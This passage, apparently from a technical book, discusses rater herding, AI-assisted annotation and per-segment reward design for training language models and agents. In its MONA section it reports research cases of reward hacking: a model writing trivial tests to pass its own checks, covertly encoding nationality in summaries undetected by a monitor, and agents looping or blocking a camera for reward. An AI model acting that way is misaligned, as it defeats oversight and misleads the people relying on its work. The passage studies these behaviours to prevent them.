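These results are the reverse of those from the *Pop Idol* experiment, where only negative reactions had an effect. The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive. Because the size and even the direction of the herding effect vary, a researcher can't correct visible ratings by subtracting a standard amount. It is much easier to hide earlier ratings until people have given their own.

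### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Herding reduces the information in a group's ratings even when it doesn't push the average in a particular direction. Averaging 30 people's ratings cancels out many of their errors if the errors are independent, but it doesn't remove the effect of a laugh that pulls all 30 ratings upward.

Suppose each of *n* raters makes an error with variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation), and any two raters' errors correlate at *r*. The variance of their average includes each rater's own variance and what every pair of raters shares:

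variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

For independent raters *r* is zero, and this is just σ²/*n*. The number of independent raters who would give an equally precise average is therefore

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If *r* is 0.2, 30 raters are equivalent to 30/6.8, or about 4.4, independent raters. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent raters cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 here.

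| Raters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 300 | 18.8 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

For the panel of 30 dial users whose average had a standard error of 3.7 points, a correlation of 0.2 between users' ratings would raise that error to 9.5 points. The researcher won't notice this by looking at the panel, because people who follow one another give more similar ratings. The standard deviation within the panel would shrink from 20 points to about 18, and the usual calculation would give a standard error of 3.3 points instead of 9.5.

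The *r* in this formula is the correlation between people's errors. Ratings can also be similar because everyone noticed that a joke was funny, and that agreement is useful. Agreement statistics can't separate shared errors from shared accurate judgments, so a high correlation between two halves of the same audience may partly reflect herding.

The formula also shows how much the seating matters in the 2010 debate experiment. If the students answered independently, the 38-point gap in Brown's share is nearly six times its standard error. If answers within each theater correlated at 0.05, its 75 students counted as only about 16 independent ones, and the gap would be about 2.6 times its standard error. At a correlation of 0.2, they counted as fewer than five, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Nobody can estimate the correlation, because there was only one theater for each line. Other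 experiments found similar results, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but using several smaller rooms for each line would have been much more convincing.

Dividing people up also helps when collecting ratings. Suppose a researcher puts the 30 viewers in five rooms of six, and errors correlate at 0.2 within a room but not between rooms. Each room is then worth three independent raters, so the five rooms are worth 15, instead of the 4.4 from a single room of 30. But this only removes influence between rooms. If all 30 viewers are tourists in Las Vegas, they may still share tastes that the television audience doesn't.

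Raters who never interact can still make the same errors, so keeping them apart is necessary but not sufficient for independence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which paid raters, working separately, checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. On average, each rater was right 75.1 percent of the time. If five such raters made independent errors and found every sentence equally hard, their majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time. The actual majority vote, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6 percent of the time. Some sentences probably misled most raters, though counting ties as "inaccurate" may also have lowered the figure.

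### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

Raters can become less independent when AI developers show them earlier scores or let them discuss an answer before rating it. But discussion also lets one person who spots a false claim point it out to everyone else. Developers can keep most of the benefits of discussion by recording each person's rating both before and after it. Loss of independence is also a concern when several people's feedback is pooled to train an AI agent.

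Showing every annotator the same label from a language model could have a stronger effect, because the model's mistakes reach all of them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators, who chose themes for quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, five annotators labeled each of 200 quotations about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

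When annotators didn't see GPT-4's suggested themes, a majority of them chose only 40 percent of those themes. When they did, this rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. All five annotators chose a suggested theme 8 percent of the time when they saw no suggestions, and 38 percent of the time when the screen had already highlighted it. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster.

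Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored higher when they judged it against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed themes and wrongly assigned ones, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unaided annotators' labels. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. Unaided annotators found four quotations in which people based decisions about vaccination on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

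Some of these changes may be improvements. With 20 themes to remember, people could easily miss one, and a suggestion might remind them of it. The experiment had no independent answer key, so it couldn't measure how often the suggestions helped. But it shows that agreement among annotators is poor evidence of quality when they have all seen the same suggestion.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a factual task with an answer key. They had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants noticed 82 percent of the spelling or digit errors, but only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, nor did starting with three wrong suggestions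 instead of three correct ones. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them.

Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. In span annotation, annotators who have to write a reason or a correction for every passage they mark may likewise mark fewer passages, and the lack of a mark would then be weaker evidence that a sentence is good.

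Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help mislead people. They focused on the 280 sentences their fact-checking model was least confident about. On these, the model was right about 60 percent of the time and unaided raters about 69 percent. Other raters saw the model's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was correct, these raters were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time and unaided raters 61.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

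Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the model was right, scoring 84 to 86 percent. But they were significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, and no more accurate overall. In a later round, when many of the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict with the model's reasoning and confidence reduced accuracy. A developer who tests a rating tool only on beginners could therefore keep using it after it has begun to make raters less accurate.

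Suggestions seem to have less influence when the answer is easy to see. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared the labels people gave to objects in pictures with and without a proposed label. People clearly leaned toward the proposal in a collection of everyday photographs and in one of kitchen objects, but weakly or not at all in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. This fits Fein and colleagues' view that people rely on others most when the material is ambiguous. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is tactful or well organized is probably more like judging a debate than recognizing a car.

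For dense feedback, it also matters which part of the rating a suggestion changes. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) had 18 people mark events in ambiguous videos and label them, for example as normal or abnormal. When a model proposed boundaries and labels for the events, people worked 23 percent faster and agreed more. The variety of labels they used barely changed, which suggests that the proposals mainly affected where people put the boundaries. Such proposals could help with span annotation, because Wu and colleagues found that annotators rarely agree on exactly where an error begins and ends. The study was small and may have missed subtler effects on the labels. A safer design would have the model propose only the boundaries and let people judge what is inside them.

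## Theory of learning from per-segment rewards

Even with careful, independent raters, a developer has to decide how a learning program should use their ratings. Ratings of individual parts can show the program which parts to change, but the program will also exploit any flaw in how the developer adds them up. Much of the theory of both effects comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior to earn more reward.

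### What a single score leaves out

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple rule for training a language model on one score per answer. The model writes an answer of *n* words or word fragments (tokens), the answer gets a score *R*, and training changes the model's settings in the direction

(*R* − *b*) × [∇log *p*₁ + ∇log *p*₂ + … + ∇log *p*ₙ]

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, ∇log *p*₁ is the change in the model's settings that would raise that probability fastest, and *b* is a baseline, such as the usual score for that prompt. Training makes every token in the answer more likely if the answer scores above the baseline, and less likely if it scores below. So training reinforces a false sentence in a good answer in the same way as the true sentences around it.

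The model can still learn to avoid the false sentence, because answers that contain it will score slightly lower on average, but this takes many answers. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each of which adds independently to the score with a variance of 1, and the rater's error also has a variance of 1. When one sentence is judged from the total score, the other nine sentences and the rater's error add noise with a total variance of 10. When the rater scores the sentence itself, the only noise is the rater's error, so about a tenth as many answers give the same precision.

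If exactly one of ten sentences is bad, finding it takes at least four yes/no comparisons, even with no errors, because three can distinguish only eight possibilities. The first might be between the original answer and a version with the first five sentences corrected. An annotator who marks the bad sentence identifies it in one step. If each comparison is right only 75 percent of the time, it provides about 0.19 bits of information. Picking one sentence out of ten takes 3.3 bits, so the search needs around 18 comparisons. Marks can be wrong too, but ordinary preference data is even less efficient than this search, because the two answers usually differ in every sentence.

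### How much more data whole-output scores need

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, estimates how much step labels help when no step in a chain of reasoning is redundant. For a chain of *n* steps, learning from final answers alone takes more examples than learning from step labels, by a factor that grows like *n*/ln *n*. That gives 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

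*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to show the opposite. It proves that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The method gives each possible step a provisional reward and adjusts the rewards until they add up to the observed totals. For example, if sentences A and B together score 5, and A and C together score 2, then B is worth 3 more than C, even though nobody rated B or C separately.

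This works only if the steps a better model would take appear often enough in the data, a condition called good coverage. If B never appears without some other sentence, no amount of data will show which of the two the points were for. The guarantee also gets weaker as outputs get longer. The limit on the error grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so outputs twice as long need eight times as much data to keep the same limit. This is a worst case, and less data may be enough in practice. A factor of 6.7 is well within the limit, so the two results are compatible, although a factor that a theorist can ignore still matters to a developer paying annotators.

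Coverage matters even more when an agent collects its own data by trying things. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that even a two-step task can be hard to learn from totals. In the problem they construct, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, it grows roughly with the square of the number of features. They also give a method that learns efficiently from totals in better-behaved problems. They warn against estimating the rewards first and then exploring based on those estimates, because the agent can get stuck in situations where it never discovers its mistake.

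### Thumbs and totals

The value of dividing an output into segments also depends on what raters report about each one. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of report. Raters either give each segment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or report its total reward with some noise.

With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, dividing an answer into more segments helps a great deal. In the model, the probability of a thumbs-up is 1/(1 + e^−*x*), where *x* is the segment's total reward. If one answer has six parts worth 1 point each, and another is the same except that one part is worth 0, their totals are 6 and 5. Rated as a whole, they get a thumbs-up 99.8 and 99.3 percent of the time, so a learner can hardly tell them apart. If people rate each part separately, a part worth 1 point gets a thumbs-up 73 percent of the time, and the part worth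 0 gets one 50 percent of the time.

Du and colleagues' limit on how much reward the learner loses while learning contains the factor

exp(*Hr* / 2*m*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *r* is the largest possible reward per step, and *m* is the number of segments. If *Hr* is 12, the factor is about 403 for one segment, 20 for two and 4.5 for four. Other terms in the limit also depend on *m*, so these figures aren't exact savings, but most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential dependence of this kind.

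When raters report totals, the number of segments hardly matters. A numerical total doesn't level off near 100 percent as the share of thumbs-up does, so the learner can still work out the rewards of individual steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same contrast between totals and thumbs-up in problems with too many possible situations to list. They also found that equal-length segments did best, with no substantial benefit from fitting the boundaries to the material.

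This result is not a good reason to prefer one-second dial readings to sentences. The theory assumes that people can rate any segment equally well and that the rating depends only on what is in the segment, but neither assumption holds for people. A second of speech may contain half a word, and a joke's set-up makes sense only with the punch line. Developers can also avoid the leveling-off by collecting comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters, so a choice between two excellent answers can be as informative as one between two mediocre answers, provided that the answers in each pair are close in quality.

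### Longer answers and profitable loops

The simplest way to use segment ratings is to add them up, but this can reward length. If every adequate sentence earns 0.3, ten sentences earn 3 and twenty earn 6, even if the second ten only repeat the first. Research on duration neglect and the peak-end rule shows that people don't judge experiences by adding up their moments, so the model would be trained to maximize a total that doesn't match people's overall judgments.

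The problem is worse for rewards learned from comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by averaging its segments' scores. Adding 1 to every segment's score raises the average of both answers in a comparison by 1, so the predicted preference stays the same. But if the developer trains a language model on the sum of the scores, the same change adds an extra point for every additional segment. Subtracting 1 would penalize every segment and could make the language model stop too soon.

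Adding up ratings can also reward going in circles. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 for moving closer to a goal, loses 0.4 for moving away and earns 1 for arriving. If it steps forward once and then arrives, it earns 1.6. Each step forward and back earns 0.2, so ten loops earn 2.0, and the agent gets more reward by never finishing. A coding assistant could face the same incentive if its user took off 0.4 for a bug and gave 0.6 for fixing it.

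This has happened in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. With an equal penalty for driving away, each circle would have earned no net reward. A more general solution builds on this idea.

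### When extra rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best behavior unchanged. A developer assigns every situation, or state, a number Φ, called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising it is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it gets the task's ordinary reward plus a bonus of

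γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that determines how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. If γ is 1, moving from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 0.6 earns 0.6, and moving back costs 0.6. A loop earns nothing:

[Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)] + [Φ(*s*) − Φ(*s′*)] = 0

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

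γ^*T* Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is just −Φ(first state), whatever the agent did along the way. Adding the same amount to every path can't change which path is best. In the example, going straight to the goal now earns 0.6, then loses 0.6 on arrival, and gets the original reward of 1.

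Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary unless the developer knows more about the task, because any other kind of bonus can make the agent prefer worse behavior in some task. Klassen explains that the ideal potential for each state is the reward the agent could still earn from it, because each move's bonus would then account for all its later consequences. Approximations can also help, and the 1999 paper reports that potentials based on the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals completed greatly reduced learning time. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning methods, the bonuses have the same effect as giving the agent better initial estimates of what its actions are worth.

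Raw human ratings don't meet this condition. A person who gives 0.6 for progress may not subtract exactly 0.6 when the agent undoes it. A potential also depends only on the state, while people may praise the same action less once they expect it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the training method TAMER, which treats ratings as a fixed reward, with COACH, which is designed for ratings that fade as the agent improves.

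The condition is simpler to check for written text, because the state is everything written so far and a model never returns to an earlier one. If γ is 1, the bonuses are safe when they add up to the same total for every complete answer to a given prompt. Sentence ratings don't meet this condition, since an answer with more well-liked sentences gets a larger total.

A developer could treat a rating as the potential and reward changes in it. A dial moving from 50 to 70 would then earn 20 points, and moving back would lose them. With the final potential set to 0, the ratings could only help a model learn some other goal faster, such as scoring well with people who judge the whole output. That protects against loops and padding, but it prevents the ratings from correcting the goal. If people who read whole answers miss a false claim and a sentence-by-sentence annotator catches it, the developer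 wants the annotation to change which answer scores highest. The theorem therefore can't protect ratings that add new information about quality, and the developer has to check for exploits in other ways.

### Dense rewards without dense labels

Developers can estimate each part's contribution from judgments of the whole instead of paying people to rate every part. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts 56 core methods, which divide credit among tokens, segments, turns or cooperating agents.

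Return decomposition, a method from 2019, gives credit to the steps that made the final reward predictable. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarize it as redistributing reward so that the expected future return is zero. Each step therefore gets credit immediately for all the later reward it is likely to lead to.

A simple way to do something similar is to predict the final score after each sentence and credit the sentence with the change. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 after the first sentence, falls to 0.2 after the second and ends at 0.3. The three sentences get +0.1, −0.4 and +0.1. These credits add up to the final score minus the initial prediction. Every answer to the prompt has the same initial prediction, so the answer with the highest final score also has the highest total credit.

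*RED* (2024) uses this approach, taking the differences between a reward model's scores for successive partial answers. It reports consistent improvements over training on a single final score in question answering, summarization, and a task that balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. The main worry is that the scores for partial answers may be inaccurate, because developers usually train reward models on complete answers and scoring a partial one requires extrapolation.

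#### Using the reward model's attention

Chan and colleagues divide a reward model's score for a complete answer among its tokens, so they don't need to score partial answers. Language models and the reward models built from them use attention, which gives each token a weight when the model combines information from the text. The method takes these weights from the reward model's last layer, scales them to add up to 1, and divides the score in proportion. If a three-word answer scores 2 and its words have scaled weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the words get rewards of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. This takes almost no extra computation because the reward model already calculated the weights when it scored the answer.

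The researchers prove that the redistribution preserves the best policy by writing it in the form covered by Ng and colleagues' theorem. For the version that replaces the final reward with the shares, a simpler argument is that each answer's shares add up to its original score, so the ranking of complete answers can't change.

They compared the method with ordinary RLHF and with a version that spread the score evenly over the whole answer.

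| Task | Attention-based | Single final score | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| One-turn dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

The figures are average rewards during training, so they partly measure how fast each model learned. In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers to the ordinary model's 69 percent of the time. But spreading the score evenly, which gives the model no information about which words were good, produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain in average reward. When the model had to write longer movie reviews, training on a single final score often became unstable, while training on the evenly spread score stayed stable. Much of the benefit of dense rewards may therefore come from delivering the reward earlier and more smoothly, rather than from identifying which words were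 good.

The method also can't reward one part of an answer and penalize another. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. In the earlier example about boiling water, the answer scored −0.35, so the true sentence would lose points along with the false one. If the answer had scored well overall, the false sentence would have gained points, perhaps more than the rest if the reward model gave it more attention weight. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) also uses attention to divide credit, but takes it from a model that predicts what an agent will encounter next. It distinguishes a step's importance for this prediction from the step's value.

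#### Learning what each segment is worth

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a reward model to score segments of text that no one has rated. They start a new segment wherever a language model's prediction of the next token is especially uncertain, assuming that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. The score of a whole answer is the average of its segment scores. Training adjusts the segment scores until the averages fit people's choices between whole answers. As in the theory of Jia and colleagues, a phrase that often appears in preferred answers gets a higher score.

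When they train the language model, the researchers switch from averaging segment rewards to summing them, which risks rewarding answers for being longer. To keep training stable, they first subtract the typical score for a segment at that point in an answer, then divide by the typical spread of those scores. They also divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

Phi3-mini, a small language model, was trained with rewards for units of text of different sizes, and an AI judge compared its answers with a reference model's. The adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers.

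| Unit that gets a reward | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |

Segment rewards did best, with an adjusted win rate 4 points above that of whole-answer rewards. They also beat whole-answer and token rewards on two other starting models. Sentence rewards raised the raw win rate by almost 4 points compared with whole-answer rewards, but the answers were 21 percent longer, and the advantage disappeared after adjusting for length. Token rewards barely helped, and did worse than whole-answer rewards on a separate set of difficult questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that a token such as "cod" means too little to be scored on its own.

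Without the adjustment for typical scores, the segment method's adjusted win rate fell from 31.1 to 19.6 percent and its answers got longer. When the researchers used an ordinary whole-answer reward model to score segments, the language model's answers shrank to an average of 691 characters and its adjusted win rate fell to 14.4 percent, below where it started. This result supports the worry about using reward models on text unlike their training data.

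#### Methods from 2026

In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate how the reward model's score would change if the language model became slightly more likely to choose each token. They compare this with the change training is about to make, and give more weight to tokens where that change should raise the score. The weights average 1 within each answer. For three tokens with scaled estimates of 1, 0 and −1, the weights would be about 2.0, 0.73 and 0.27.

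This method outperformed GRPO, a common training method that treats all tokens in an answer alike, in all four settings the researchers tried. The settings covered two model families and both lightly trained and fully instruction-trained starting versions. But because all the weights are positive, the method still reinforces a bad sentence in an otherwise good answer, though less than the rest.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to estimate, after each token, how likely the answer is to end up correct. Parts of the same answer can then get credit of opposite signs. In the paper's example, a model makes a mistake in a problem but later corrects it. The estimated chance of success falls at the mistake and rises at the correction, so training can discourage the mistake and encourage the correction. If the two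 changes are equal, they cancel out, and the model gains no credit overall by making mistakes in order to fix them.

To improve the estimates, the researchers show the second model several other attempts at the same problem and whether each succeeded. From these, the second model can learn what a correct answer looks like and what mistakes the first model tends to make. It must not see the rest of the attempt it is judging, because it would then predict the known result at every token, leaving no difference between the predicted and actual results to learn from. In the researchers' tests, this method assigned credit more accurately than standard methods, and the language models improved faster. It needs several attempts with known outcomes, which are easy to get for mathematics problems with an answer key but expensive when people have to judge every attempt.

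Jia and colleagues give a theoretical reason to reward changes in the expected result. They prove that a good step reward is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average action. Rewarding each step with the expected total reward after the action can lead to worse behavior. Intuitively, an agent in a promising position would collect a high reward at every step just for staying there, as in the bicycle example.

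None of these methods adds information beyond what people reported about the answers. If everyone who judged the whole answer missed the false sentence, nothing in their judgments trains the reward model to mark it down, however finely the model divides the score. Dense human labels are most likely to be worth their cost when the annotator notices things that whole-output judges miss. When the outcome is easy to check and the data is varied, computed rewards can provide much of the same help for less money.

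### Rewarding a forecast of each step's value

All the methods so far let an early step earn credit for what happens later. This is useful if the later reward is right, but it also teaches an agent to take early steps that set up later cheating. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing that incentive through "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be, and training rewards the step based on that judgment and its immediate result, but not on anything that happens afterward.

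In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses its action at step *i* to maximize

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where *r*ᵢ is the reward at that step. With MONA, it maximizes only

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer recognizes the value of each step.

This would stop the loops in the earlier example. When the agent is next to the goal, it can reach it and earn 1, or move away and lose 0.4. Moving away makes sense only because the agent can then earn 0.6 again, and MONA doesn't count that later reward. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not future states or rewards.

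One experiment compared MONA with ordinary training on coding problems. A language model first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward for passing its own tests. An AI judge rewarded tests for being correct but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well on them even though its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on the good ones. The judge gave the same feedback in both cases, so the improvement came from preventing later rewards from influencing the test-writing step.

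In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality had no effect on the decision.

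MONA rules out many of the computed rewards described above, because they score a step using what happened after it. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's forecast with the result of passing the summary to a fixed copy of the model that made the decision. The agent soon learned to covertly encode nationality in the summary in a way that the copy detected. So the overseer has to judge whether a step seems good without seeing how it turned out, and loses information that would often improve the rating, such as whether a piece of advice worked.

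The agent also inherits the overseer's mistakes. If an overseer overrates confident answers, MONA will train the model to sound confident. MONA also can't prevent exploits that take only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. The overseer's forecasts needn't be perfect, though. The researchers added noise to the forecasts in a simple simulated world where an agent could block a camera to collect extra reward. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task without cheating, although the agent sometimes had to look more than one step ahead.

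MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of a move that experts first took for a blunder, played by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. When the researchers published MONA, they thought it was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of the time and intended it for much more capable ones.

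The MONA paper recommends making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. That favors a whole function over a line of code if the line means little by itself. Ordinary dial readings are poorly suited to MONA because people turning a dial usually report how they feel at that second, not how useful they expect the segment to be later.

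## Trials in which people rate an AI agent while it acts

The closest AI counterpart to a dial test is a session in which someone watches an AI agent play a game or control a robot and rates it from moment to moment. Unlike a television pilot, the agent changes in response to the ratings, sometimes within seconds. The task often has its own score, so researchers can check whether the ratings improved the agent without relying on anyone's opinion.

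### What a trainer's rating means

Researchers first have to decide how the agent should interpret a rating. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats it as a judgment of what the agent has just done. The agent learns to predict the rating for each available action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't plan ahead to collect more praise, so it has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions just to accumulate positive ratings.

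*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to learn from images and tested it on an Atari bowling game. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 ratings. To allow for reaction time, the program applied each rating equally to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, or 76 steps at 20 steps a second. Six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than their trainers. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes. Two standard methods that learned from the game score alone failed to learn a useful strategy in 15 minutes.

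People can therefore train an agent to play better than they do themselves. This is weaker evidence for dense feedback than it seems, because trainers tended to wait until the pins fell before rating. Their ratings usually came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered, and many were in effect ratings of a finished throw. The agents did worse when Warnell and colleagues gave most of the credit to the last second of play.

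COACH, a later method, treats a rating as a measure of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behavior. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed why this might be more realistic. They had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden tiles. For two rounds, some people saw the dog do badly, some saw it do all right and some saw it do well. In the third round, everyone saw the same acceptable but roundabout route. People rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among those who had seen the dog do badly, −18.3 among those who had seen it do all right and −10.8 among those who had seen it do well. The last two averages did not differ significantly, but both were lower than the first.

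COACH therefore uses ratings as estimates of an action's advantage. Suppose crossing the forbidden tiles is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +5 for a dog that always crosses the tiles, −5 for a dog that always takes the best route, and 0 for a dog that always takes the detour. So a trainer who stops praising a habit the dog has learned is giving the right feedback, and COACH does not change the habit.

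With TAMER, an agent can unlearn a behavior when praise for it fades. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a small robot many quick rewards for stopping in front of a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stopped, and the trainer rewarded it once. This reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted rating for stopping, and the robot drove forward. With COACH, any praise for stopping makes stopping more likely. The robot learned five behaviors with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simplest with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use COACH's strengths.

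Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can also perform suboptimally under three kinds of feedback, including the kind it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

Trainers also differ in how they give feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which some trainers mainly rewarded correct actions, others mainly punished wrong ones, and some hardly responded. Instructions can change what silence means, so an agent that treats silence as neutral will misread a trainer who responds only when something is wrong. Asking for ratings at fixed intervals is one way to avoid this problem. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement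 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment comparing ratings that a robot system requests with ratings that people volunteer, including the effort each takes.

### Praise as communication

TAMER and COACH both assume that people are commenting on behavior. The simplest alternative is to treat each rating as a reward and have the agent collect as much reward as it can. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, tested whether the feedback people give would work as reward. They asked 39 people to rate single moves by 24 virtual dogs, which were supposed to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. The ratings ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1).

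Thirty-six of the 39 people gave ratings that would have let a dog earn a net reward by going in circles. One circuit, up the path, through the garden and back to the start, earned an average of 1.20 over its six moves. Ho and colleagues also asked which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would prefer, and used those answers to decide whether the longer circuits would leave the dog better off. Misjudging how a dog would weigh a scolding against praise therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

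People followed two main strategies. Fifteen people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rated where the dog ended up, praising it for stepping onto the path even when it was walking away from the house.

Phasing out praise as a dog improves would remove the loops, but trainers in a later experiment did this only partly. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven simulated days, the six-move circuit no longer earned significantly more than zero, but people still gave the correct steps along the path an average of about 0.43.

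Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train dogs that actually learned from their ratings. Some dogs tried to maximize praise, while others treated it as evidence of what the trainer wanted. Trainers taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated praise as evidence reliably learned to go into the house. The others tended to stay on the path collecting praise, and their trainers did not respond by praising them less. A simulated trainer that rewarded entering the house and punished wrong moves could teach every kind of dog, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

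This is good evidence that most people don't naturally give ratings that an agent can safely add up. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says the central theoretical contribution of this line of research is recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. Surprisingly, the largest real-time trial of dense ratings added them to the reward and got good results.

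### Fifty people and a mouse

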